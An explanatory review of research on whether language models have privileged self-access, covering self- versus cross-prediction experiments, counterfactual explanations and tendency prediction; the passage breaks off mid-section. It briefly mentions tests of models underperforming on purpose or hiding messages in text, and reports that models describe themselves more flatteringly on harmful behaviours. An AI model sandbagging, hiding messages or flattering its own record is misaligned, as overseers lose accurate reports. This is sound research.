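# Negative results for privileged self-access in language models

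## What privileged self-access means and how it is tested

A model has privileged self-access if it can obtain information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence does not have. The notion comes from philosophy and psychology, where it describes how people know their own minds. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother. Alice knows what she is thinking about, but someone watching her does not.

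Several research groups have tested whether large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have access of this kind to themselves. The results matter to developers, who could ask a model what it is disposed to do, or how far to trust one of its answers, if its replies carried information that is hard to get from outside. If they carry none, asking a model about itself is no better than asking a second model about it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that privileged access seems possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Many of the tests have come out negative, and researchers disagree about what a negative result means.

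### Some technical terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can calculate the probability of a whole sentence from these outputs by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without asking the model a question. To produce an answer, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often.

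In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is therefore "a" 70% of the time, counting "cat" and "bat". Much of the research on self-access consists of asking models for small facts like these about themselves.

A language model turns input text into output probabilities through many layers of computation. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Each layer reads the hidden state and adds to it, so the hidden state at a given layer is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Hidden states can contain information that never appears in the model's answer.

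A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's hidden states. To build one for sentiment, they run the model on texts labeled positive or negative, record the hidden states at some layer, and train the classifier to predict the labels from them. If the probe works on new texts, the hidden states at that layer contain enough information to recover the label. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model uses the information in its computation, and that a complex enough probe may be inferring the label from unrelated cues. A working probe also does not show that the model could put the information into words.

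Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. Developers supply example inputs with the outputs they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its computations, to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. In research on self-access, the examples are often questions about a model's own behavior, paired with the correct answers.

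### Why an accurate self-report is not enough

When GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, outputs "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", the statement is true. But Binder and colleagues think it is unlikely to come from introspection, because it was probably in the model's fine-tuning data or prompt. Another model with the same data could produce the same statement about GPT-4o.

Other cases are harder to classify. The preprint of *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) discusses the sentence "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the training data contained many corrections of the model's arithmetic, anyone who saw them could draw the same conclusion, so the sentence is probably not introspective. It could be introspective if the data contained no such corrections. The report's wording and accuracy are the same in both cases, and only the source of the information differs.

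A model can also infer a fact about itself from the text in front of it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient whose temperature someone takes during sleep. The patient wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report by way of the thermometer, but a nurse could have done the same. Similarly, a language model that writes a sentence and is then asked whether its sampling temperature was high or low can judge from how odd the sentence is, and so can any other model that reads it.

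Song and colleagues therefore define introspection by comparison with an outsider. They count a process as introspection if it yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation. The process can make mistakes and still qualify. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people also make mistakes when they explain their own behavior.

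### The two-clause definition

The definition behind most of the experiments is the one in *Looking Inward*. In the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Binder and colleagues define introspection as the ability to access facts about oneself that do not follow, logically or inductively, from one's training data alone. Since nobody can easily check what does and does not follow from a data set of that size, they test a "closely related criterion" that an experiment can measure. It concerns a model, M1, and a fact, F. M1 counts as having introspected on F when both of these clauses hold:

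1. Asked about F, M1 gives the right answer.
2. A second and stronger model, M2, gets the same question and has the data that M1 trained on, yet does not come up with F.

The first clause alone would admit the sentence about GPT-4o, but the second excludes it, along with anything a competent model can work out, such as the second digit of 9 × 4. The definition does not specify how M1 arrives at the fact.

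The preprint differs from the published text in ways that matter for the later disputes. In the preprint, Binder and colleagues introduced the two clauses with "more precisely", as the exact form of the definition, and specified that M2 may use M1's training data both for fine-tuning and as examples in its prompt. In the published text, they leave out that specification and treat the clauses as a measurable stand-in for the definition. They also add a footnote that shows how the stand-in can differ from the definition. M2's failure to predict F is informative, but it does not prove that F cannot be derived from the data, because a better observer might have derived it. Any advantage measured against one particular M2 is therefore provisional.

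Binder and colleagues limit what the outsider may see, whereas Song and colleagues limit how much computation the outsider may use. Read strictly, the limit on computation is harder to satisfy, because anyone who can query a model can find the second letter of its answer by asking it the question, which takes about as much computation as asking it for a prediction. Song and colleagues do not pursue this objection, and they cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged self-access.

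### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

The experiment that tests the two clauses compares two models' predictions of the same facts. The target model, M1, predicts its own behavior (self-prediction), and the observer model, M2, also predicts M1's behavior (cross-prediction). The self-advantage is the accuracy of self-prediction minus the accuracy of cross-prediction.

In an invented example, researchers give the target the prompt "What is the next tree? Oak, elm, ash" at temperature 0, and it answers "birch". In a separate conversation, with no record of that answer, they ask it: "Suppose you were asked the following: What is the next tree? Oak, elm, ash. What would be the second letter of your response?" The correct reply is "i". The target has to reply without written reasoning, because otherwise it could write out "birch" and copy the letter. The researchers ask for a letter instead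 of the tree because a model could get the tree right by ignoring "Suppose you were asked the following" and simply answering the question about trees.

The observer receives the same hypothetical question. It cannot run the target, but it has learned from thousands of records of the target's answers. Suppose the target names maples and walnuts more often than any other tree, so that "a" is the most common second letter in its answers. An observer that has learned only this tendency will reply "a", which is wrong when the target's answer is "birch". If the target also tends to name a birch whenever a list ends in "ash", an observer may have learned that too, and it will then correctly reply "i". The target can use the same regularities to predict itself, because it was fine-tuned on the same records. It may also be able to compute the answer "birch" internally and read off the second letter,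 a hypothesized mechanism that Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. A single item cannot show whether the target does this, but over thousands of items, a target that does more than apply learned regularities should predict its own answers more accurately than the observer does.

A fair comparison requires the two models to have equal evidence. Binder and colleagues fine-tune both on the same number and mix of examples of the target's behavior, then test both on kinds of task absent from those examples. Fine-tuning a target to predict itself also shifts its behavior a little, so they train the observer on the shifted behavior, which should favor the observer slightly. The experiment does not fully meet the second clause, because the observer does not receive all of the target's training data. Binder and colleagues assume that examples of the target's behavior are roughly as good.

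Tests must also control for general ability. A capable observer may predict a weak target better than the target predicts itself, simply because it is better at the task. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), for example, a stronger model from Alibaba's Qwen family could outperform Meta's Llama at explaining Llama's own behavior. Such a result might hide a small amount of self-access in Llama. Conversely, a capable target may seem to have self-access when it is only more skilled than a weak observer. Binder and colleagues control for ability by testing each pair of models in both directions. If GPT-4o predicts itself better than Llama predicts it, and Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o predicts it, a difference in general ability cannot explain both results.

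### Three possible outcomes

Accuracy means little without a baseline. If a model outputs an even number in 80% of number-sequence tasks, a predictor that always replies "even" scores 80% without learning anything about individual cases. For each model, task and property, Binder and colleagues use as their baseline the score from always guessing the target's most common answer. The tree example then has three possible outcomes, shown here with invented percentages and a baseline of 40%.

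| Result | Target predicts itself | Observer predicts target | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target does not beat the baseline | 39% | 38% | Target cannot do the task, so the comparison is uninformative |
| Target beats the baseline but not the observer | 55% | 56% | Null result |
| Target beats the baseline and the observer | 55% | 43% | Self-advantage of 12 points |

Writers often treat the first two as the same result and say that models "cannot introspect". When a target does no better than the baseline, it has shown no usable knowledge of its behavior from any source, privileged or not. Binder and colleagues got this result in early experiments in which models had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a reply. Most models failed to beat the baseline, and the researchers left these properties out of the main comparison because a task that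 models cannot do at all cannot reveal an advantage. Song and colleagues had a similar result in their temperature experiment. Models that judged their own temperature did no better than models that judged another's, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that privileged access is missing. But accuracy in both conditions was no better than chance, so the result is good evidence that the four models tested could not report their temperature in this setting, and weaker evidence about privileged access in particular.

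A null result bears on the dispute only if the target can predict itself to some degree and an observer does as well or better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports such a result. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on claims about its own behavior and on claims about the other's. Training improved the predictions, and in both pairings the model trained on the other's behavior did as well as the one trained on its own.

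Researchers can also put the evidence in the prompt, without fine-tuning. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own measured behavior and predicted how they would behave in further tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model serving as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 from the same records, so the models showed no sign of drawing on useful knowledge of themselves beyond what the records contained.

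Some studies have also found a self-advantage. Binder and colleagues report one for GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 70B on short, simple tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behavior helped predict that behavior better than explanations by models from other families did. Under the behavioral definition, introspection either consists in a self-advantage or is shown by one, so these findings can count as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) defend a stricter, metacognitive definition, under which privileged access is necessary but not sufficient. The report must also come from a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another of the model's own states. Under this definition, a self-advantage does not establish introspection, and it is debatable how much a null result counts against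 it.

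## Models trained to predict their own behavior

Several studies of self-access, including *Would this change your answer?* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take their method from experiments that Binder and colleagues ran in 2024 on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. In those experiments, models had an advantage over other models in predicting their own short answers, but on one kind of task a model predicted itself well and another model predicted it just as well.

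### What the models learned to predict

Binder and colleagues drew the training prompts from six sources. In three, the target continued a Wikipedia sentence, a list of countries or a list of colors. In two, it made a choice about gaining money or power, and in the last, it answered multiple-choice science questions. They recorded the target's answer to each prompt and computed a simple property of it, such as its second character, its first word, whether it began with a vowel, whether it was one of two listed options, or whether it was the more wealth-seeking choice. A training set had about 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct value of the property.

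The test prompts came from six other sources, including lists of animals, sentences from stories, and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, but the properties to predict stayed the same. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of the country it would name was tested on the second character of the animal it would name. Success therefore shows that the skill carries over to new prompts, but not that it extends to new kinds of facts about the model.

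### The self-advantage

After training, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o reached 49.4% on its own behavior, and Llama reached 36.6% on GPT-4o's. A difference in general ability cannot explain both gaps, of 17 and 13 points, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 points and none on new prompts from the six training sources. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was too weak for the task.

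The researchers varied the amount of training data to test whether the observer only needed more examples. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. That is slightly higher than in the main comparison, but still 13 points below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

Another concern was that both models had been asked what "you" would do, even though the observer was predicting a different model. Felix Binder, the first author, acknowledged in a forum discussion that this wording might have lowered the observer's accuracy and that the team had not tested for this. The version published at ICLR includes the test. When Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model", GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself.

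A real gap remains after the controls, but they do not identify its source. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an objection from some researchers, who attribute the gap to similarity. They argue that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself.

Binder and colleagues also sampled the target's answers at temperature 1 and compared how often each property occurred with how often a model predicted it. The training examples contained only the target's most likely answer, with no information about how likely the alternatives were. On the second character of animal names, training on its own behavior cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, had an error of 21.3. Llama had therefore learned something about its own distribution of answers that was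 not in the examples. But it showed no clear advantage of this kind on ethical choices or on questions about listed options.

### Changing the target's behavior

If a trained model only remembered facts about itself, its predictions should go out of date when its behavior changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples were ordinary prompts and answers, with no hypothetical questions. This training also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts outside the examples, and the researchers asked it to predict its behavior on prompts where its answer had changed.

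The predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The figures were 43.6% and 22.5% for the first word of the answer, 24.9% and 18.3% for the third character, and 76% and 24% for ethical choices. The ethical-choice figures add up to 100% because that property has only two values and the value had changed on every test prompt, so random guessing would score 50% on each.

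This experiment had no observer model, so it does not measure a self-advantage, but it is evidence against the idea that the model was repeating what it had learned about its earlier self. Binder and colleagues argue that another model would be unlikely to foresee how the second round of training would change GPT-4o's answers elsewhere. That seems plausible, but they did not train another model to test it. The result was also fragile, since models began to lose the ability to predict themselves with more than 1,000 examples.

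*Strangers to Themselves* reports a less favorable result for broader behaviors. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior improved some narrow self-predictions, but it also changed the behavior, and the model's answers partly described how it had behaved before training.

### Where the advantage did not appear

The negative results in *Looking Inward* do not all bear on privileged self-access in the same way.

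| Test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models predicting themselves | About equal to the baseline, with GPT-4o slightly above it | Mostly uninformative |
| Properties of long answers | Most models did not beat the baseline | Uninformative |
| Giving way to "Are you sure?" | Llama 74.5% on itself, GPT-4o 76.5% on Llama, baseline 50% | Null result |
| Other tests of self-knowledge | Little or no gain from self-prediction training | Not classifiable, as there was no observer |

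Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 32.6% of the time, Llama 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%. These scores are low partly because the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, and Binder and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong prediction. The scores show that the models did not readily predict their own behavior, but they are poor evidence about what information the models had, because a model that refused might have been able to predict correctly.

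The failures on long answers come from the early experiments on story characters and reply length. In the same experiments, the researchers also asked whether a film review would be positive or negative, and most models again did not beat the baseline.

Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage on two tests that asked models about outside influence on their answers. In one, a model answered a multiple-choice question, and the researchers asked whether it would change its answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the other, the user mentioned that a Stanford professor favored option B, and the model had to say whether its answer would have been different without that remark. Trained models beat the baseline on both tests. GPT-4o beat Llama by two points on the first, but this is best read as a tie.

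The preprint is inconsistent about these tests. Its appendix lists both among the properties that models fail to predict, but later reports that trained models beat the baseline. The published text describes the models as unable to detect such biases in their own answers, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's 74.5%. Llama could predict when it would give way, but GPT-4o could too, and only GPT-4o's success bears on privileged self-access. *Would this change your answer?* notes that later tests with hints have given mixed results.

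Binder and colleagues tested whether self-prediction training improved self-knowledge more generally. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tasks about what a model knows of itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before training and 0.48 after. A control version of GPT-4o, trained on similar tasks that it could solve from examples in the prompt, scored 0.49. Scores on one task rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but in that task a model predicts its own tokens, which closely resembles the training. The researchers also tested whether a model could coordinate with a copy of itself, underperform on purpose, or hide messages in text, and saw no clear gains. These results show that the training taught a narrow skill. They don't show whether another model would have done as well on the same tasks, because all the comparisons are between versions of GPT-4o.

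### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the successful predictions come from self-simulation. The proposal depends on how a model produces text. One run through all of its layers, called a forward pass, yields the probabilities for a single next token. The researchers did not let models write out any reasoning, so a one-character prediction had to come from one forward pass. Their example is a hypothetical question about the second character of the answer to "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount". The model would have to do the following:

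1. In the earlier layers, it processes the sentence inside the question much as it would if someone had asked for the completion directly.
2. By some middle layer, its hidden state contains the answer it would have given, "Fuji".
3. Later layers apply the requested property to that answer and arrive at "u", which the model outputs.

The observer can carry out the same steps, but in step 2 it produces its own completion. If GPT-4o would write "Everest" where Llama writes "Fuji", GPT-4o would predict the wrong letter for Llama by simulating itself.

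This account fits the positive results well. The same weights produce both the answer and the prediction, which explains why the target does better and why its predictions change when further training changes its behavior. The account could also explain the result on probabilities, if the hidden state in step 2 contains several candidate answers with different strengths. Binder also mentions that GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own answers fairly well but had trouble extracting a property from them, as one would expect if step 2 worked and step 3 did not.

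Long answers, such as stories, are harder to simulate because the model runs a forward pass for every token, and each token depends on the ones before it. A single pass cannot perform hundreds of these steps. Even a few may be too many, since GPT-4o trained to predict its own behavior failed to beat the baseline on the third word of its answer.

Length only partly explains the failure on film reviews, because self-simulation is not the only way to predict a review. A person who dislikes horror films can predict that they would give one a bad review without composing it, and a model with usable knowledge of its own tastes could do the same. The failure suggests that the models had no such knowledge or could not apply it.

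Self-simulation explains the "Are you sure?" result less well. The model can already see its first answer, so to simulate itself it would need to work out which option it would choose after the user's challenge and compare the two. On a multiple-choice question the new answer can be a single letter, so length should not prevent this, and one might expect a self-advantage. At least two explanations would reconcile the null result with self-simulation. The comparison may add one step too many for a forward pass, in which case Llama's 74.5% came from regularities in the training records, which GPT-4o also had. Or Llama may simulate itself, but GPT-4o tends to give way on the same questions and so can use its own reaction as a guide.

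*Strangers to Themselves* offers some support for the idea that models abandon correct answers on similar material. It measured how often each model did so in different exam subjects. A given model's rate correlated at 0.67 with the average rate of the other models, but at only 0.37 with the model's own predictions, even when it saw the exact questions. These rates are for whole subjects and different models, so they do not settle what happened with Llama and GPT-4o. Still, they show that an observer can know a good deal about when a model will abandon a correct answer without any access to that model.

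Binder and colleagues inferred self-simulation from the behavior of the models they tested, but nobody has confirmed that it occurs in those models. They left it to future work to look for self-simulation inside an open model such as Llama.

### Does the task only rephrase the question?

When the researchers presented their results on an online forum, some readers doubted that the experiment had anything to do with introspection. They argued that fine-tuning may simply teach a model to ignore the words "Suppose you were asked the following". The model would then be answering an ordinary two-step question, such as "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?" Models can answer other two-step questions without writing down the intermediate result. For example, a model can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this view, it is also unsurprising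 that a model agrees with its own choice of country more often than another model does.

Binder replied that, without fine-tuning, the models' predictions were mostly no closer to their own behavior than to that of other models, with Llama as the main exception. The critics answered that untrained models may be confused by the hypothetical wording, and that training removes the confusion. The high rate of refusals before training makes that explanation more plausible.

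Binder also replied that even the simple strategy should count as minimal introspection, because if a model reliably gives the right letter where other models would have answered differently, its reply carries information about that model. He compared this to the trolley problem, in which people learn something about their own values by imagining whether they would divert a runaway trolley. He conceded that much depends on the question. Predicting its own answer about the capital of France reveals nothing specific to a model, but predicting whether it would charge customers a subscription fee might.

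The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. "Ignore the hypothetical, choose a country, read off the letter" is almost the same procedure as self-simulation. Both descriptions predict a self-advantage on short answers, updated predictions after a change in behavior, and trouble with long answers, so none of the experiments can distinguish them. The two sides still disagree about whether to call the procedure "introspection". It qualifies under the two-clause test, which does not restrict how a model arrives at a fact. It does not necessarily qualify under the metacognitive definition, because a model can choose a country and read off a letter without representing the choice as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a position between the two, crediting models with privileged access to their own learned concepts but finding no evidence in these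 experiments that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

Another critic argued that a model with real access to itself should not need training to use it. Binder answered that the training may bring out an existing ability, since models are unlikely to have encountered such questions before. He pointed out that accuracy stopped rising after a certain amount of data. A test without fine-tuning would provide more direct evidence.

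### Self-prediction without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, ran such a test. They describe it as isolating a model's access to its "arbitrary preferences", meaning choices for which there is no correct answer that every capable model would give. The models received no training on anyone's behavior and could not write out reasoning before they made a prediction. There were four tasks with 796 items in total:

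- **Word prediction.** The model names a particular word, such as the second or third, of the answer it would give to an open-ended prompt.
- **Ethical dilemmas.** The model predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most.
- **Prompt reconstruction.** The model sees a text it has written and picks out the prompt that produced it from a set of paraphrases.
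- **Clues.** The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

Naphade and colleagues compared how well each model predicted its own behavior with how well other models predicted it on average. Models were generally better at predicting themselves (p = 0.021). This was true even of Qwen3-235B, which was worse at self-prediction than the other models. Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on others, and none led on all four. Nearly all the models scored above 90% on the clue task, so its results showed little difference between them.

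The result counters the objection that self-prediction appears only after training, but it is a weaker test of privileged access than the one by Binder and colleagues. Their observers had learned from thousands of records of the target's behavior. The observers here had no such records, so the target may have predicted itself better only because they knew too little about it. The result is also averaged across observers. The two-clause definition requires a stronger observer to fail, and an average can hide one that predicts as well as the target.

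It is also unclear how arbitrary the preferences were. As evidence that models answer differently, Naphade and colleagues report the similarity between the two closest answers from eleven models. The averages ranged from 0.77 for the clue task to 0.94 for the dilemmas, where 1 is the maximum possible similarity. Two texts about the same dilemma will resemble each other whatever they conclude, so these figures are weak evidence of how distinctive each model's choices were.

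The dilemmas are relevant to the earlier failures with long answers because the model has to predict the conclusion of reasoning it has not yet written. GPT-5.2's predictions of its reasoned choice were closer to the actual choice than its immediate answers were, so a newer model may be able to predict something about a long output. But this comparison is between two prompts given to the same model, and an observer might improve just as much if told to predict a reasoned choice.

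Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the smaller Qwen3-32B. When they asked it to predict the choice it would make after reasoning, one of its later layers drew on the dilemma's text more evenly than when they asked for an immediate answer. Copying this pattern into the immediate-answer condition reproduced 23.9% of the shift in the model's choice. They conjecture that the model considers the dilemma more broadly when it has to predict its own reasoning. If so, the improvement could come from reading the dilemma more carefully, which the model can do without simulating its reasoning or having information that an observer lacks.

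## Models explaining what would change their behavior

People are more likely to ask why a model made a mistake, which part of a prompt caused it, or how the model would act in an untested situation than to ask for the second letter of its answer. Such explanations are hard to check because the true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown. Researchers therefore edit the prompt, run the model again and record whether the behavior changes. They call the edited prompt a counterfactual, and a good explanation should help predict how the model responds to it.

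*Would this change your answer?* contains a typical case. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, was asked to explain a script with a function that generates random numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and these names had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Someone who wanted to know whether the names mattered without running the experiment could ask Gemma, or show its response to a different model and ask that one.

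### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* collected thousands of such cases. An automated investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read a model's responses to real user prompts, picked out unexpected behavior and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. The paper turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, since each came from a hypothesis the investigator had chosen to test.

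The null result mentioned earlier was found with claims of this kind. The observer did as well as the target for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each target and its observer trained on the same 23,944 examples, which showed one of the target's responses followed by a claim and required a yes or no answer. The test used 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

All four trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8 or matched it, although Opus had no training on the target's behavior and saw only the response and the claim. A capable reader can apparently work out from the response alone much of what is predictable. In a separate test on Gemma, the researchers gave Opus three tools that describe a model's hidden states in words, but these did not help. Opus rated a true claim as more likely than a false one 81.4% of the time without the tools and between 80.8% and 81.2% of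 the time with them. The researchers leave open whether the hidden states lack the relevant information or the tools fail to bring it out.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a large self-advantage on a narrower task, with models of the same families and size. They added a randomly chosen hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice exam questions. An explainer model had to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. After both models were trained on Qwen's behavior, Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Without training, Qwen got both right only 8.9% of the time, mainly because it rarely predicted that the hint had made a difference.

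Both of these trained scores concern Qwen's behavior, so on their own they could reflect one model being better at exam questions. But Llama did better than Qwen at describing parts of Llama's hidden states in Li and colleagues' experiments, so a general difference in ability is a less likely explanation. An advantage also isn't guaranteed on tasks about outside influence, since Binder and colleagues found a tie on the "Are you sure?" test.

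*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* covers a wider range of questions. Its nine tasks include predicting whether an edit would change an answer, how often it would do so, and how often a given feature would appear in the output. Even strong models made simple mistakes in these predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school math problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini did so in all 10. In a separate conversation, the researchers showed each model the edit and asked whether it would change the answer, and both models said it would not.

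The researchers then trained three open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct predictions. All three improved, but the gains did not consistently favor self-prediction. Qwen's success at explaining Llama, mentioned earlier, came in estimating how often an edit would change an answer. On the same task, pairing Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did show an own-model advantage. The researchers conclude that success depends at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it is explaining itself. The result is therefore better evidence that the advantage is unreliable than that it is absent.

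### Predicting tendencies across situations

A developer may also want to know a model's general tendencies, such as how often it gives in to pressure or misuses a tool. *Strangers to Themselves* tests these on nine benchmarks with twelve configurations of nine models, three of which were run both with and without written reasoning. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how often a model showed the behavior under various conditions, such as different exam subjects in the test of giving in to pressure. They then correlated the measured rates with predicted ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between conditions perfectly, and 0 that they did not track them at all.

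The researchers varied how much information the models received and which target they were asked about. The table gives the average correlation with the target's behavior.

| Information in the prompt | Target asked about itself | Target asked about "capable AI agents in general" | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
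| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With the exact questions, the difference between asking a model about itself and asking it about AI agents in general was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.35 in the last column is the result for an average of several noisy guesses, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. It therefore does not show that a typical outside model predicts the target better than the target predicts itself.

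Another comparison avoids this problem by scoring the same answers against different models' behavior. If a model's answers draw on knowledge of itself, they should fit its own behavior better than that of other models. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. Answers about AI agents in general showed a similar small difference, so the researchers do not treat the 0.02 difference as evidence of self-knowledge.

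A null result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing specific to itself to know. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each benchmark was particular to one model. The share was only about 4% on a test of which exam subjects are hard for a model, where the models largely agreed. It was among the highest on DiscrimEval, which measures how a person's demographic group affects a model's decisions about them. DiscrimEval is a single-turn test, so a model that sees the exact questions has everything it needs to predict its behavior. Self-prediction reached 0.26 there, the same as when models were asked about AI agents in general. This is stronger evidence against self-access than the results on long tasks with tools, where the models had to predict a whole interaction from its opening situation.

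Self-predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what remained of the models' behavior after the researchers removed everything that the average behavior of other models could predict. This correlation came from DiscrimEval and the test of giving in to pressure. It could reflect a small amount of self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the questions in a way that the other models' behavior did not reflect.

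The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answer more flattering. On behaviors where a high rate is harmful, the models' predictions about themselves from a description were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their predictions about AI agents in general. A developer who cannot test a behavior directly may therefore do better to ask the model about AI agents in general than about itself.

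### Explanations that help someone else predict

The studies described so far scored a model's predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scores a target model's free-form explanations by how much they help another model, the predictor, guess the target's decisions. For example, the target receives a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. The predictor then sees a second patient who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain, and guesses the target's decision about that patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

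The researchers call their measure Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, and the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative value means it misled the predictor. Across 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, the 18 target models had NSGs between 11.0% and 36.5%.

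Any sensible explanation might help the predictors, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced the target's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family and chose predictors from outside both families.

| Target's family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Uplift in points (95% interval) |
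|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The uplift is consistent but small. Explanations from other model families provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the target model's own explanations. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without help, an uplift of 3 points in NSG corresponds to less than 1 point in accuracy.

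The comparison is also easier for the target than the one in *Would this change your answer?*, because the outside model was explaining its own decision and had no record of how the target behaves. Suppose two models both diagnose heart disease in the same patient, one because of his age and the other because of his chest pain. Each explanation may be accurate about the model that wrote it but would mislead a predictor of the other model. An observer that had seen thousands of the target's diagnoses might learn that it relies on age. The result is good evidence that explanations contain information specific to the model that writes them. It does not support the researchers' stronger conclusion that this information cannot be derived from the model's inputs and outputs, since the outside model had seen only one of the target's answers.

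The benefit may also depend on the kind of decision. *Would this change your answer?* applied a similar test to unusual behavior in open-ended conversations and found that explanations from models without extra training did not help predictors. After training on the investigator's findings, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they named specific causes with confidence and were often wrong. The paper suggests that the difference from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* may come from the tasks. A diagnosis from a short list of features offers few possible reasons, whereas a long conversation offers many.

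### Reporting learned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker's score for an option was

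w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

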